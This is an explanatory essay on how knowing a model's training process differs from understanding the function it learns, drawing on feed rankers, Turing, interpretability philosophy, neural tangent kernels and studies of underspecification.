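# Understanding how a model is trained and understanding what it has learned

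## Training and the function it produces

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure finds by trial and correction on examples. Spam filters, chatbots and the programs that order social media posts are all machine-learning models. Engineers choose the examples, the measure of success, the layout of the program and the method of correction. These choices, along with some randomness, make up the training process. The process produces a learned function, which is a mapping from inputs to outputs together with the internal steps that carry it out. An engineer can know every setting of the training process and still be unable to say what the learned function computes.

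### The parts of a training process

A feed ranker is a model that orders the posts on a social network. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes one called Feed SR, which handles most of the traffic on LinkedIn's feed. It takes in a member's history and a batch of candidate posts. For each post, it outputs the probability that the member will click, like, comment, share or linger.

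The training data record which posts members saw and how they responded. LinkedIn keeps up to 1,000 recent posts per member from the past year, in order. Engineers already shape the function when they prepare this data. They randomly discard about nine in ten of the posts that drew no click. They also shuffle the posts within each visit, because a member who lingers over one post is more likely to linger over the next. Without shuffling, the model could reduce its errors during training by using reactions from a few moments earlier, which have not happened yet when LinkedIn ranks a real page.

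The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. For Feed SR it is a measure of prediction error called binary cross-entropy:

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability of an action, and y is 1 if the member took the action and 0 if not. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 when the member acts and about 2.3 when the member doesn't, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The formula doesn't include time on the site or the number of likes. LinkedIn tries to increase both in a later step, where it computes a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities for each post, sorts the posts by that sum and applies some business rules.

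The architecture is the structure of the calculation that uses the numbers. Feed SR uses a transformer, in which the calculation for each item in a sequence can draw on the items before it. A smaller network then combines the transformer's output with other facts about the candidate post and the member to produce the probabilities. The optimiser is the method for changing the numbers after each batch of examples. LinkedIn uses a standard one called AdamW.

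The seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. It determines the model's starting values and often the order of its training examples. *Anti-Distillation* (2020) explains that two models with the same architecture and training examples can match in average accuracy and still disagree badly on individual cases. Fixing the seed doesn't fully remove these differences in a large system, because many machines work in parallel and their corrections arrive in an order that nobody controls.

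Anil, Gadanho and colleagues (2022), in *On the Factory Floor*, measured how much predictions differed between two trainings of the model that Google used to predict clicks on search advertisements. For each example, they divided the gap between the two predictions by their average, then averaged the results over all examples. For deep networks the figure was as high as 20%, equivalent to one model estimating a 9% chance of a click and the other 11%. Some standard remedies, including fixing the starting values, either failed to narrow the gap or narrowed it but made the model less accurate. A smoother activation function (the simple nonlinear function that a network applies between layers) reduced the figure to below 10%, but the engineers could not remove the effect of chance entirely.

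The same engineers describe a hypothetical case in which the twins give the same estimates for certain advertisements but for different reasons. Model A trains first on many examples where popular advertisements sit at the top of the page, and it attributes the clicks to position. Model B happens to train first on the rarer examples where popular advertisements sit lower down, and it attributes the clicks to relevance. Once Google deploys them, A will probably show fewer advertisements, since it undervalues good ones in low positions. The two models will then differ more, because the advertisements each one selects go into its later training data.

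### One step of training

Training consists of one small operation, repeated an enormous number of times:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The letter w stands for the list of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. L(w) is the objective, here the model's prediction error on the current examples with those weights. The gradient, ∇L(w), is a second list of the same length. Each entry gives the rate at which the error would rise if one weight increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. The learning rate, η (eta), is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The arrow means that the new list of weights replaces the old one. The gradient points in the direction of greater error, so subtracting it moves the weights towards lower error.

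*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the simplest kind of click predictor, from an earlier generation of Google's advertising system. Each example is a list of features x. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a probability p with the function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a). The gradient is (p − y)x, the error times the features, where y is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise.

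Suppose a toy feed ranker has three features: whether the post comes from a friend, whether it contains a video and whether it advertises a job. Their weights are 0.2, −0.4 and 0.5. A member sees a friend's video, so x is (1, 1, 0), the weighted sum is −0.2 and the predicted chance of a click is 45%. The member clicks, so the error p − y is 0.45 − 1 = −0.55. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first two weights each rise by 0.055, to 0.255 and −0.345. The job weight doesn't change, because the job feature was 0 for this post. The model would now predict a 47.8% chance of a click on the same post.

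Deep networks use the same step. The gradient is harder to compute because a change in an early layer alters everything after it, but a standard procedure called backpropagation computes all the entries in one backward pass. Engineers also refine the basic formula. The resulting update rule, called the optimiser, affects what the model learns, so a description of where a model came from should include it. McMahan's group gave every weight its own learning rate, which shrinks as that weight receives corrections, so the weight for a rare word keeps changing in large steps after the weights for common words have settled. This cut their measure of ranking error by 11.2%, and they regarded 1% as a large change in their business. On Google's later model, Anil and colleagues gained 0.44% in accuracy from a new optimiser, compared with 0.13% from doubling the size of the network.

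During training, nobody decides what a weight is for. The engineer supplies the error measure and the examples, and each training step uses them to adjust the weights.

### What exists when training stops

When training ends, the model consists of a file of weights and the ordinary code that multiplies and adds them in the right order. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers in the AGORA archive of AI laws, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. In a system like LinkedIn's, training resumes regularly because engineers update the ranking models every day on new interactions, so the weights change a little from one day to the next.

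Anyone who has a trained model's file can run it. In May 2026 the social network X released a small trained version of its ranker as an archive of about three gigabytes, with code that runs it from end to end. According to X's documentation (2026), users can get predictions from it without training anything. They can also print every weight, alter one and see what changes. In these respects, an outsider with the archive can do about as much with it as X's own engineers can, even without knowing anything about how the model was trained.

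All this access reveals less about a deep network than one might expect. The three weights of the toy ranker are labeled, so a reader can see that a friend's post scores higher. McMahan's model had billions of weights, but they were in a single layer, so an engineer could still look up the feature each one belonged to. In a deep network, most weights multiply the outputs of other weights. A weight in the third layer scales a quantity that only the first two layers define, and the file does not record what that quantity stands for.

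Running the model gives the output for one input at a time, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Feed SR, for example, takes in a history of up to 1,000 posts. Even if we ignore the content of the posts and record only whether the member clicked on each one, there are 2^1000 possible histories, a number with 302 digits. A claim about all of them requires an account of what the weights do that is shorter than a list of every output.

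### Rules that a person writes

Older feeds came with a short account of how they ranked posts, because someone had written the ranking rule. Facebook's first ranking system, EdgeRank, used three elements, which MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* lists as affinity, weight and time decay. These are roughly how close the reader is to the author, how much a given kind of post or reaction counts, and how old the item is. In a simple rule of this type, a post's score might be closeness times importance times freshness. The engineer who wrote that rule would know without any experiment that doubling the closeness doubles the score, that a post never gains by getting older, and that its wording makes no difference. These statements hold for every possible post, including posts that nobody has written yet.

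According to the Daily Dot, Facebook replaced EdgeRank with machine learning around 2011. Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager for the feed's ranking, later said the new model had as many as 100,000 weights. EdgeRank's three elements still affected the ranking, but no one could calculate it by multiplying them on paper anymore.

Many systems since then have been part rule and part learned function. When Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, a former Facebook data scientist, Jeff Allen, found the formula in one of the accompanying files. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, the formula taken at face value made a like worth half a retweet, a reply worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered worth 75. People had set those multipliers, but each one applied to a probability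 predicted by a trained network. A reader could learn from the published values how much a likely reply mattered, but not which posts the network would rate as likely to draw replies, or from whom.

The part of a ranking system that people write by hand has been getting smaller. X still computes its final score as a weighted sum of predicted actions, with negative weights for blocks and reports, but it claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". (A hand-engineered feature is a quantity someone defined in advance, such as how often a member has liked a given author's posts.) Hertel and colleagues dropped about 80% of the features that LinkedIn's previous ranker used. They kept counts of a post's popularity, which can't be calculated from a single member's history, and longer-term counts of how members interact with particular authors. X also kept some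 simple rules, such as a filter that removes posts containing a word the user has muted. An engineer can check that filter by reading it, but nobody can check the order of the remaining posts in the same way.

### Turing's two remarks

Alan Turing recognized that engineers might build a working machine without being able to explain how it works. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposes a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In section 3, Turing considers what should count as a machine. He wants to allow every kind of engineering technique, and to include a working machine whose "manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors" because their method was largely experimental. He also wants to exclude human beings born in the usual way. These conditions conflict because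 engineers might rear a person from a single skin cell, which few would call building a thinking machine. He therefore drops the first condition and admits only digital computers.

A digital computer follows a table of instructions that somebody wrote, but in section 7 Turing returns to the possibility of a machine its makers can't explain. He suggests writing a simple program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it, partly through reward and punishment. The machine's teacher, he writes, will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what the pupil does. He expects this most in the later education of a machine with a well-tried starting design. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, though Turing adds that even there achieving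 this takes a struggle.

Turing also asks how a machine's rules can change if they completely describe how it will react. He answers that learning changes only lesser rules that hold for a while, and he suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In Feed SR's case, the update formula and the architecture, which engineers wrote and know thoroughly, correspond to the constitution, and the weights correspond to the legislation.

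In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing treats learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. He thinks a random search is better than a systematic one because very many behaviours would probably do so. If there are that many, knowing that the teacher is satisfied reveals little about which one the machine has learned.

The teacher of a learning machine has this kind of ignorance despite having full access to the machine. In another passage, Turing describes ignorance that comes from secrecy. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict a new one. He could have solved that puzzle for them by handing over the program.

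Turing foresaw all of this with little experience of teaching machines. By his own account, he had taught one child-machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He never says how much he means by "to some extent". That now matters to the companies that train and run learned systems, and to everyone those systems affect. Do the companies know only how a change in training would change the model, or can they also explain why the finished model gives a particular output? Which of the two do they need to know to correct such a system, or to limit its effects on a society?

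## Two kinds of understanding and how to tell them apart

The familiarity an engineer feels with her fifty-first feed ranker is poor evidence that she understands it. Philosophers of science tend to judge understanding by what people can do with their knowledge. James Woodward ties explanation to intervention. Someone who can explain why a pendulum takes two seconds to swing back and forth, rather than having only memorized the number, can also work out how long it would take on a longer string. Woodward adds that answers like this hold over a limited range of conditions. The textbook formula for the pendulum, for example, is accurate for small swings and increasingly wrong for large ones.

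Henk de Regt adds a further demand, intelligibility. A theory is intelligible to scientists who can see roughly what it implies without doing the full calculation. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) use a notion of "pragmatic understanding" that combines both demands. A researcher has pragmatic understanding of a system if she can anticipate its characteristic behaviour without exact calculation and can also intervene on it successfully.

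Ruling out the exact calculation matters a great deal in machine learning because it is nearly always available. The file is enough to run a model, and anyone with the data, the code and enough money can train it again. People can do this without understanding the model, just as they can run programs on their computers without understanding them.

### Six questions about a trained model

Six questions apply this standard to machine learning. "Compute" in the table means the amount of calculation that goes into training.

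| Question | Example for a feed ranker | How to check the answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the loss be with ten times the compute? | How far would the error in predicting clicks fall? | Train the larger model | Process understanding |
| What would happen if training left out one data source? | Engineers remove every record of a share | Retrain without it | Process understanding |
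| Why did the model give this output? | It put a stranger's video above a friend's news | Change the supposed cause, keep everything else and run the model again | Function understanding |
| What will the model do on a kind of input that nobody has tested? | Posts that mix two languages | Run it on such inputs | Function understanding |
| Which internal change would remove one behaviour only? | It stops favouring long posts and otherwise ranks as before | Make the change and measure both | Function understanding |
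| What will the model do to a market or an electorate? | Less political news reaches voters | Study the market or the voters | Neither |

Process understanding is the ability to predict how a change in training would change the resulting model. Function understanding is the ability to explain why a trained model gives an output and to predict what it would do on untested inputs. Someone could have both and still get the question about markets and electorates wrong, because the answer depends on how people respond to the model.

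A person has to answer before anyone carries out the check, since otherwise she is reporting a measurement instead of predicting the result. Her answer also has to be better than a simple guess. For inputs that resemble the test data, guessing that the model will do "about as well as it did in our tests" will often be right, so the question about untested inputs is only worth asking when those inputs differ from the test data in some definite way.

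The questions also differ in difficulty. An engineer can often answer the question about compute by extending a curve through the results of smaller training runs, without knowing why the curve has that shape. This is still process understanding, but a narrow sort. Explaining a single output is easy to do badly, because people can invent a plausible story for almost any output. If the story is that the video ranked high because a friend commented on it, the engineer can test it by removing the comment and checking whether the rank falls. Removing one behaviour is probably the hardest, because the engineer has to know which part of the calculation produces the behaviour and what else depends on that part. A filter that hides the unwanted posts doesn't count, because it discards some of the model's output without changing the function.

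Someone who knows how a model was trained can sometimes answer a question about the function it learned. An engineer who knows that the training data contained no Welsh might guess that the ranker handles Welsh posts badly, and she might be right. Finding out how often such guesses are right takes experiments.

A hospital model shows how someone can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the other. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts a case from Rich Caruana and his colleagues in which a model that predicted a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. A doctor who discovered that rule would know something about the function and could foresee how adding "asthma" to a patient's record would change the prediction, but she might not know where the rule came from. The hospitals had treated patients with asthma more aggressively,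 and fewer of them died. Someone who knew that could predict that records from a hospital with no such policy would produce a different model. Neither person would necessarily foresee that if a hospital used the predictions to decide who needs care first, patients with asthma would receive less aggressive treatment, and the low risk the model had learned for them would no longer be true.

### Secrecy, transparency and other neighbours

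Outsiders often can't answer any of the six questions, for reasons unrelated to how models learn. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, separates three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring: secrecy on the part of a company or state, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. Publishing the code and teaching people to program would deal with the first two. LinkedIn's engineers already have the code and can read it, but because of the third source they may still be unable to say why Feed SR put one post above another.

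A company can also publish one part of a system and keep another secret. X released its ranker with the weights but not the training data, and another company could publish its training recipe but withhold the weights.

*Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) calls opacity shallow when the people whose data a system uses don't know what it does, standard when the analysts don't know either, and deep when the analysts cannot possibly know. Failing one of the six questions doesn't establish deep opacity, because the questions test only what a person can answer today. An engineer who fails one may pass it in a few years with better tools.

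The word "interpretability" causes more trouble, because researchers use it for several properties, which Lipton tried to separate. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has a plain meaning of its own. Both are properties of the trained model that make it easier to understand, but neither guarantees understanding. A clerk could correctly calculate a small network's output by hand without knowing the reason for it. The meaning assigned to a weight can also mislead. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk could be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has information about old age, infancy and weak immune systems.

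Lipton uses a third term, algorithmic transparency, for the training method. For a linear model, a mathematician can prove that training will converge to a single solution, even on data that nobody has collected yet. This is process understanding. Lipton contrasts all three properties with post-hoc explanations, which people or programs produce afterward, for example by pointing to similar cases. These explanations may be useful to a doctor even if they don't match what the model did, but they count as function understanding only if they pass the check in the table.

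Kathleen Creel instead divides transparency into three kinds, which *Contextual Trust* (2023) explains as corresponding to levels at which one can describe a program. Functional transparency, which she also calls algorithmic, is knowledge of the rules the program follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data and hardware, including accidents such as cosmic rays damaging a detector's readings. One can seek each kind for both a training program and the model it produces, so Creel's scheme is independent of the distinction between process and function.

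Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, apply her scheme in this way. They consider the procedure for training a deep network transparent in both its rules and its code, and note that students in a first course often write parts of it themselves. They consider the trained network opaque in both respects. A person can inspect its weights, but Duede and Davey call this a numerically trivial kind of transparency. Having the weights lets a person carry out most of the checks in the table, but it doesn't help them answer in advance.

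They compare a trained network with a computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to checks on 1,834 graphs, which took a supercomputer more than a month. No one can read the whole proof. But Appel and Haken could have said at any moment which graph the computer was examining and what it was doing with it, because it was doing what they would have done by hand. Now suppose that a mathematician trains a network to recognize graphs that need only four colours. It makes no mistakes in testing and approves all 1,834 graphs within a minute. The mathematician could still say which graph the network was examining, but not how it was reaching a verdict. People can therefore understand a calculation that is far too long for anyone to follow from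 start to finish, so length isn't the only thing that makes deep networks hard to understand.

Duede and Davey also think that mathematicians can gain knowledge from an opaque network, provided that it writes out a proof and an ordinary, well-understood program checks each step. This seems right, but such knowledge is also distinct from function understanding. The checker gives the mathematician good reason to believe the theorem without showing her how the network came up with the proof.

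*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) compares several philosophers' accounts of opacity, including the two distinctions closest to this one. Florian Boge separates how a deep network learns from what it learns. Anders Søgaard separates why a network gives a certain output for an input from why its weights took the values they did, given the training data. What both say about the finished model comes close to function understanding, but what they say about training differs from process understanding. Søgaard's question about training concerns how each weight got its value. An engineer may have no idea why a certain weight ended up at −0.07 and still be right that a ranker trained without job advertisements will misjudge them.

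*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* also reports Emily Sullivan's argument that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to represent, limits scientific understanding, rather than complexity or opacity themselves. She is concerned with using a model to understand the world. In the pneumonia case, a scientist could know the rule about asthma perfectly and still not know whether asthma protects people.

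### The argument from compactness

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a reason to expect process understanding and function understanding to come apart. They are mainly interested in the brain, and they want neuroscientists to spend more time on how brains learn and less on what each connection does. Their case rests on artificial networks, where researchers can see everything. It comes down to three premises:

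1. To understand a system, people need a compact description of it.
2. The recipe for training a network is compact. A program that learns to recognize objects takes fewer than 100 lines of code.
3. A network that copes with a complicated world has no compact description, or at least none that anyone has found.

They conclude that people currently understand the training recipe far better than the trained network. They allow that this may change, or that someone may prove it can't.

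They give little support for the first premise, saying that practitioners feel they need a compact description and that nobody has yet managed without one. An encyclopaedia can't be reduced to a page without losing almost everything in it, yet a reader can look up one entry, understand it and correct it without touching the others. Similarly, no single engineer knows all of a big operating system, but the people who maintain its parts can say what will happen if they change them. In both cases, people need a short description of the relevant part and some assurance that the rest won't interfere. Explaining one of a model's outputs or removing one of its behaviours may need no more than that.

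Lillicrap and Kording consider a related reply from physics. Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough for many accurate predictions. They accept that a similarly rough description might help predict something simple, such as eye movements, but doubt that it would work for the brain's more complex abilities. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. They argue that any description short enough to grasp would leave out too much to predict these abilities.

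This is a good objection to a summary that has to recognize cats or play Go by itself, but it has less force against one that has to explain why the network classified one picture as a cat. Lillicrap and Kording set a very high standard for a useful description, which is that programmers could use it to write the network directly without training it. A person could answer the questions about the function in the table using a description that falls well short of that standard.

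The second premise is true as stated. The code is short, and practitioners get a lot out of it. Lillicrap and Kording point out that people who know the recipe can vary it to build systems for new tasks, whereas someone who has no idea how learning works can do little with a file of weights beyond its original task. Part of this is out of date, because developers now routinely download a model's weights and adapt them to new purposes by training them further, often without knowing much about the original data. But they still have to know how training works, which was the main point.

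The trouble is that a short rule can have consequences that nobody can foresee. Stein and Raidl give an example from population biology:

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Here x is the size of a population as a share of some maximum, and each generation's size determines the next. A schoolchild can apply the rule, but few people would guess its results from looking at the formula. After ten generations, a population that starts at 0.51 is at 0.530, while one that starts at 0.52 is at 0.996.

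They argue that training a network is like this in some respects. In one experiment they cite, a network failed to learn at all under one method of choosing its starting weights but learned under another, and the two methods drew the weights from distributions that differed in a single parameter. Stein and Raidl conclude that engineers often have to guess at such settings. A more hopeful reading is also possible, since the method that worked has become a standard choice, and engineers who use it now know roughly what they will get. Lipton agrees with the main point. He wrote in 2016 that researchers did not understand how the optimization methods of deep learning work, and could not guarantee in advance that these methods would work on a new problem. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that we "undeniably understand" the code, unless understanding the code means being able to read it.

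The recipe is also short because it leaves out the data, as Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge. Research papers on image recognition and Go describe the architecture, the objective and the learning rule in a few equations, then refer the reader to the data. "We can not communicate the data sources in any straightforward sense," Lillicrap and Kording write. You could read out the label of every picture in a training set and describe what it shows, and your listener would still have no grasp of the set as a whole.

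They go on to say that people still understand how the networks come about, but the concession weakens this claim more than they admit. Without the data, the recipe doesn't produce any particular network, since the same hundred lines could learn to recognize birds or tumours. Someone who can't take in the data can predict the effect of dropping a source when its role is obvious, as with the job advertisements, but will have trouble otherwise. Stein and Raidl cite a case in which researchers altered a single training picture, too slightly for anyone to see, and changed the model's answers on 16 of 30 test pictures. The researchers designed the alteration to do damage, so the case doesn't show what an ordinary change would do, but it does show that looking through the data isn't a reliable way to find out. Process understanding is therefore incomplete too, and part of what is missing is the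 same mass of detail about the world that makes the function hard to describe.

That detail is the best support for the third premise. Lillicrap and Kording use balloons as an example. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a system that knows them must have stored them, along with similar facts about thousands of other things.

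Their comparison of games is less convincing, because we can infer very little about the length of a game's rules for playing well from the number of possible games. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) allows 255,168 different games, and a player who follows three rules will never lose. For Go, they count 10^1600 games even when they include only reasonable ones, with about 800 moves and 100 options for each move, and nobody has found a short set of rules for playing well. But in Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A thousand heaps of up to a thousand counters each can be in about 10^3000 different positions, yet the winning method fits in a sentence: the player writes the heap sizes in binary and always leaves an even number of 1s in every column. Go may be harder to summarize than Nim, but not because of its size.

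They also cite research on shrinking networks. In 2019, engineers could not readily compress a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, although Lillicrap and Kording mention a possible exception. That figure reflects the techniques of the time and measures how small a working network can get. A novel has about as many words, and people read novels without difficulty. They cannot read the compressed network because its individual numbers have no separate meanings that anyone knows.

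In one sense, even a superb Go player can have a very short description. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, began with random moves and learned entirely from games against itself. The rules of Go, the training code and the random seed therefore determine its weights, apart from variations caused by hardware, and all of these would fit in a small booklet. But nobody could learn from the booklet why AlphaGo Zero prefers one move to another. The third premise should therefore require a description that is short and that a person can use without an enormous calculation. With that change, the premise fairly describes what researchers had failed to find by 2019, and it leaves open whether they will find it.

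### Deriving a function without understanding it

AlphaGo Zero's booklet is an extreme case of something true of every trained model. In principle, complete knowledge of training entails the learned function, because the data and their order, the code, the seed and the behaviour of the hardware together fix every weight. Anyone who knew all of these could reproduce the function by running the training again. But she would only have the same weights the company already had, and would understand them no better than before.

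Stein and Raidl contrast this with weather forecasting. A meteorologist can't measure the state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors in her measurements grow until her forecast is useless. She can never be sure whether the fault lies in her equations or her measurements. People who train networks have neither problem, because their code is the training process itself and they can read the starting weights exactly, but they still struggle to predict what will happen.

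A small example makes it possible to see the whole derivation at once. Kernel regression is a method of prediction that compares a new input with every training input. The kernel, K(x, x′), is a formula that measures how similar two inputs are. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + …

There is one coefficient α for each training example, and their values have to make f give the right answer on every example. Take the kernel K(x, x′) = 1 + xx′ and just two examples. When the input is 0 the answer should be 0, and when the input is 1 the answer should be 1. The similarities are K(0, 0) = 1, K(0, 1) = 1 and K(1, 1) = 2, so the coefficients must satisfy two equations:

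α₁ + α₂ = 0

α₁ + 2α₂ = 1

The solution is α₁ = −1 and α₂ = 1. The learned function is therefore

f(x) = −K(x, 0) + K(x, 1) = −1 + (1 + x) = x

The model returns whatever number it receives.

The kernel formula and the statement f(x) = x describe the same function, but they are useful for different things. Suppose someone asks why the model returns 2 when the input is 2. According to the kernel formula, the first training example contributed −1 and the second contributed 3. This answer is complete and correct, but it's strange, because nothing about an example whose label is 0 suggests that the model should subtract 1. "It returns its input" is a much better answer, and it covers every other number too. However, the kernel formula shows how the function depends on the training data, which f(x) = x does not. If the label of the second example had been 3, the coefficients would have been −3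 and 3, and the function would have been 3x. If the second example had been missing, the only remaining equation would have been α₁ = 0, and the model would have returned 0 for everything.

The sum is easy to read because the kernel is so simple. Even with a billion examples, every term would have the form α(1 + xx′), so the sum would still reduce to a constant plus a multiple of x, which is a straight line. The sum for a more complicated kernel would not reduce this way.

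Gradient descent on a network leads to a formula of the same kind. Suppose that one training step uses a single example x′, the model's output for it is too high by an amount e, and the objective is half the squared error. The step changes the weights by −ηe∇f(x′), where ∇f(x′) lists how much the output for x′ would change with each weight. The output for any other input x then changes by approximately

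−ηe ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The product is large when the same weights affect the outputs for both inputs, so that a correction for one carries over to the other. For a straight line f(x) = a + bx with adjustable a and b, the lists are (1, x) and (1, x′), and their product is 1 + xx′, the kernel from the example.

In a deep network the lists depend on the current weights, so the product normally changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) found in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that if the layers are infinitely wide and the starting weights have a suitable scale, the product becomes a fixed kernel that training does not change. This kernel depends on the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights. Training such a network to completion on squared error gives kernel regression with that kernel, plus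 a correction for the random function the network computed at the start.

This gives a mathematician an exact expression for what the network has learned, in terms of its training examples. She could use it to calculate the effect of removing any of them. But for a billion examples, finding the coefficients means solving a billion equations containing 10^18 similarities, each calculated separately through all the layers of the network. The resulting sum has a billion terms, which would take about 32 years to read at one term per second. Nobody knows how to reduce those terms to a rule like "it returns its input", so the derivation, though complete, doesn't answer the questions about the function.

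Real networks have even less theory behind them. Their layers have finite width, and their kernels usually change during training, as the network changes which inputs it treats as similar. An infinitely wide network's kernel can't change, so the formula leaves out much of what makes deep networks useful. Feed SR also departs from the theorem's conditions in other ways, since LinkedIn trains it on cross-entropy instead of squared error, and AdamW rescales the step for each weight. The closest thing to an exact formula for such a model is a sum over every training step, with a different kernel at each step.

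## How far knowledge of training predicts what a model learns

### Two features that always agree

Suppose a feed ranker predicts a member's interest in a post as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures how close the member is to the post's author and x₂ measures how often the two exchange messages. For both features, zero is average and negative values are below average. In the training data, x₁ and x₂ happen to be equal for every post, and the target, the member's interest, equals that same value.

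When both features equal c, the prediction is (w₁ + w₂)c, which is correct whenever the weights sum to 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, 0.1) and even (1000, −999) all fit the data perfectly. Testing on new posts from the same source wouldn't distinguish these pairs, because the features are equal there too.

Which pair the training finds depends on where it starts. For a post whose features are both 1, half the squared error is

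L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

The derivative of the loss with respect to either weight is w₁ + w₂ − 1. Each step of gradient descent therefore moves both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. Suppose the weights start at (0.6, −0.2) and the learning rate is 0.1. The prediction is 0.4, too low by 0.6, so each weight rises by 0.06, to 0.66 and −0.14. The prediction is now too low by 0.48, and every later step removes another fifth of the remaining error. The sum of the weights approaches 1 while their difference stays at 0.8, so the weights approach (0.9, 0.1).

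| Starting weights | Difference w₁ − w₂ | Final weights | Prediction for (1, 1) | Prediction for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.6, −0.2) | 0.8 | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.8 |
| (−0.2, 0.6) | −0.8 | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | −0.8 |

The input (1, −1) might be a post by a close friend who rarely writes. Each model's prediction for it is w₁ − w₂, the one quantity that training did not change. The first model predicts average interest, the second predicts strong interest, and the third predicts that the member will want to avoid the post.

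An engineer who knew the starting weights could work all this out in advance, and could also predict the effect of some changes to the training. If she added one post with features (1, 0) and a target of 1, only the weights (1, 0) would fit, and training would reach them from any starting weights. If she instead added a small penalty on large weights, as engineers often do to discourage memorization, all three runs would end near (0.5, 0.5), because that pair has the smallest sum of squares among those that fit. The penalty would then determine how the model ranks friends who rarely write, even if she hadn't considered them when she added it.

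In a deep network, training also leaves many combinations of weights almost unconstrained, but nobody can list them or say which inputs would expose them.

### Models that agree only on the test

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They distinguish this from a fault in the data. Some training photographs for a skin-cancer detector showed surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already found suspicious, and the model relied on the ink. Anyone who knew about the ink could have predicted that a retrained model would have the same defect. The pneumonia model's rule about asthma also came from a fault in the data. When the process is underspecified, two models it produces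 have different defects, so an engineer who knows the data still can't predict which defects her model will have.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how large these differences can be. They took BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs began with the same BERT weights and used the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer varied.

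On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions, and all 100 were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 questions. The researchers then gave the models a harder test, designed to catch a model that relies on shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are identical. On pairs like this one, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, when guessing would have given 50%. An engineer who had trained only one of these models could not have told from its standard score where in that range it fell.

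The disagreement was also quite narrow. The models performed fairly consistently on five of the harder test's six main categories. Someone who had examined a few of the models could have predicted most of the behaviour of the rest, except on word order.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They retrained production-grade models, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and then tested them on inputs chosen to reveal how they worked. They found underspecification in every area. They advise testing explicitly for any behaviour that matters, because a good average score doesn't guarantee it.

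*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports Juneja and colleagues' finding that McCoy's 100 BERT models fall into two groups. Models that use sentence structure occupy one region of low error and models that match words occupy another, with higher error in between. The training runs therefore learned roughly two strategies rather than countless different ones, and small chance differences determined which one each run learned.

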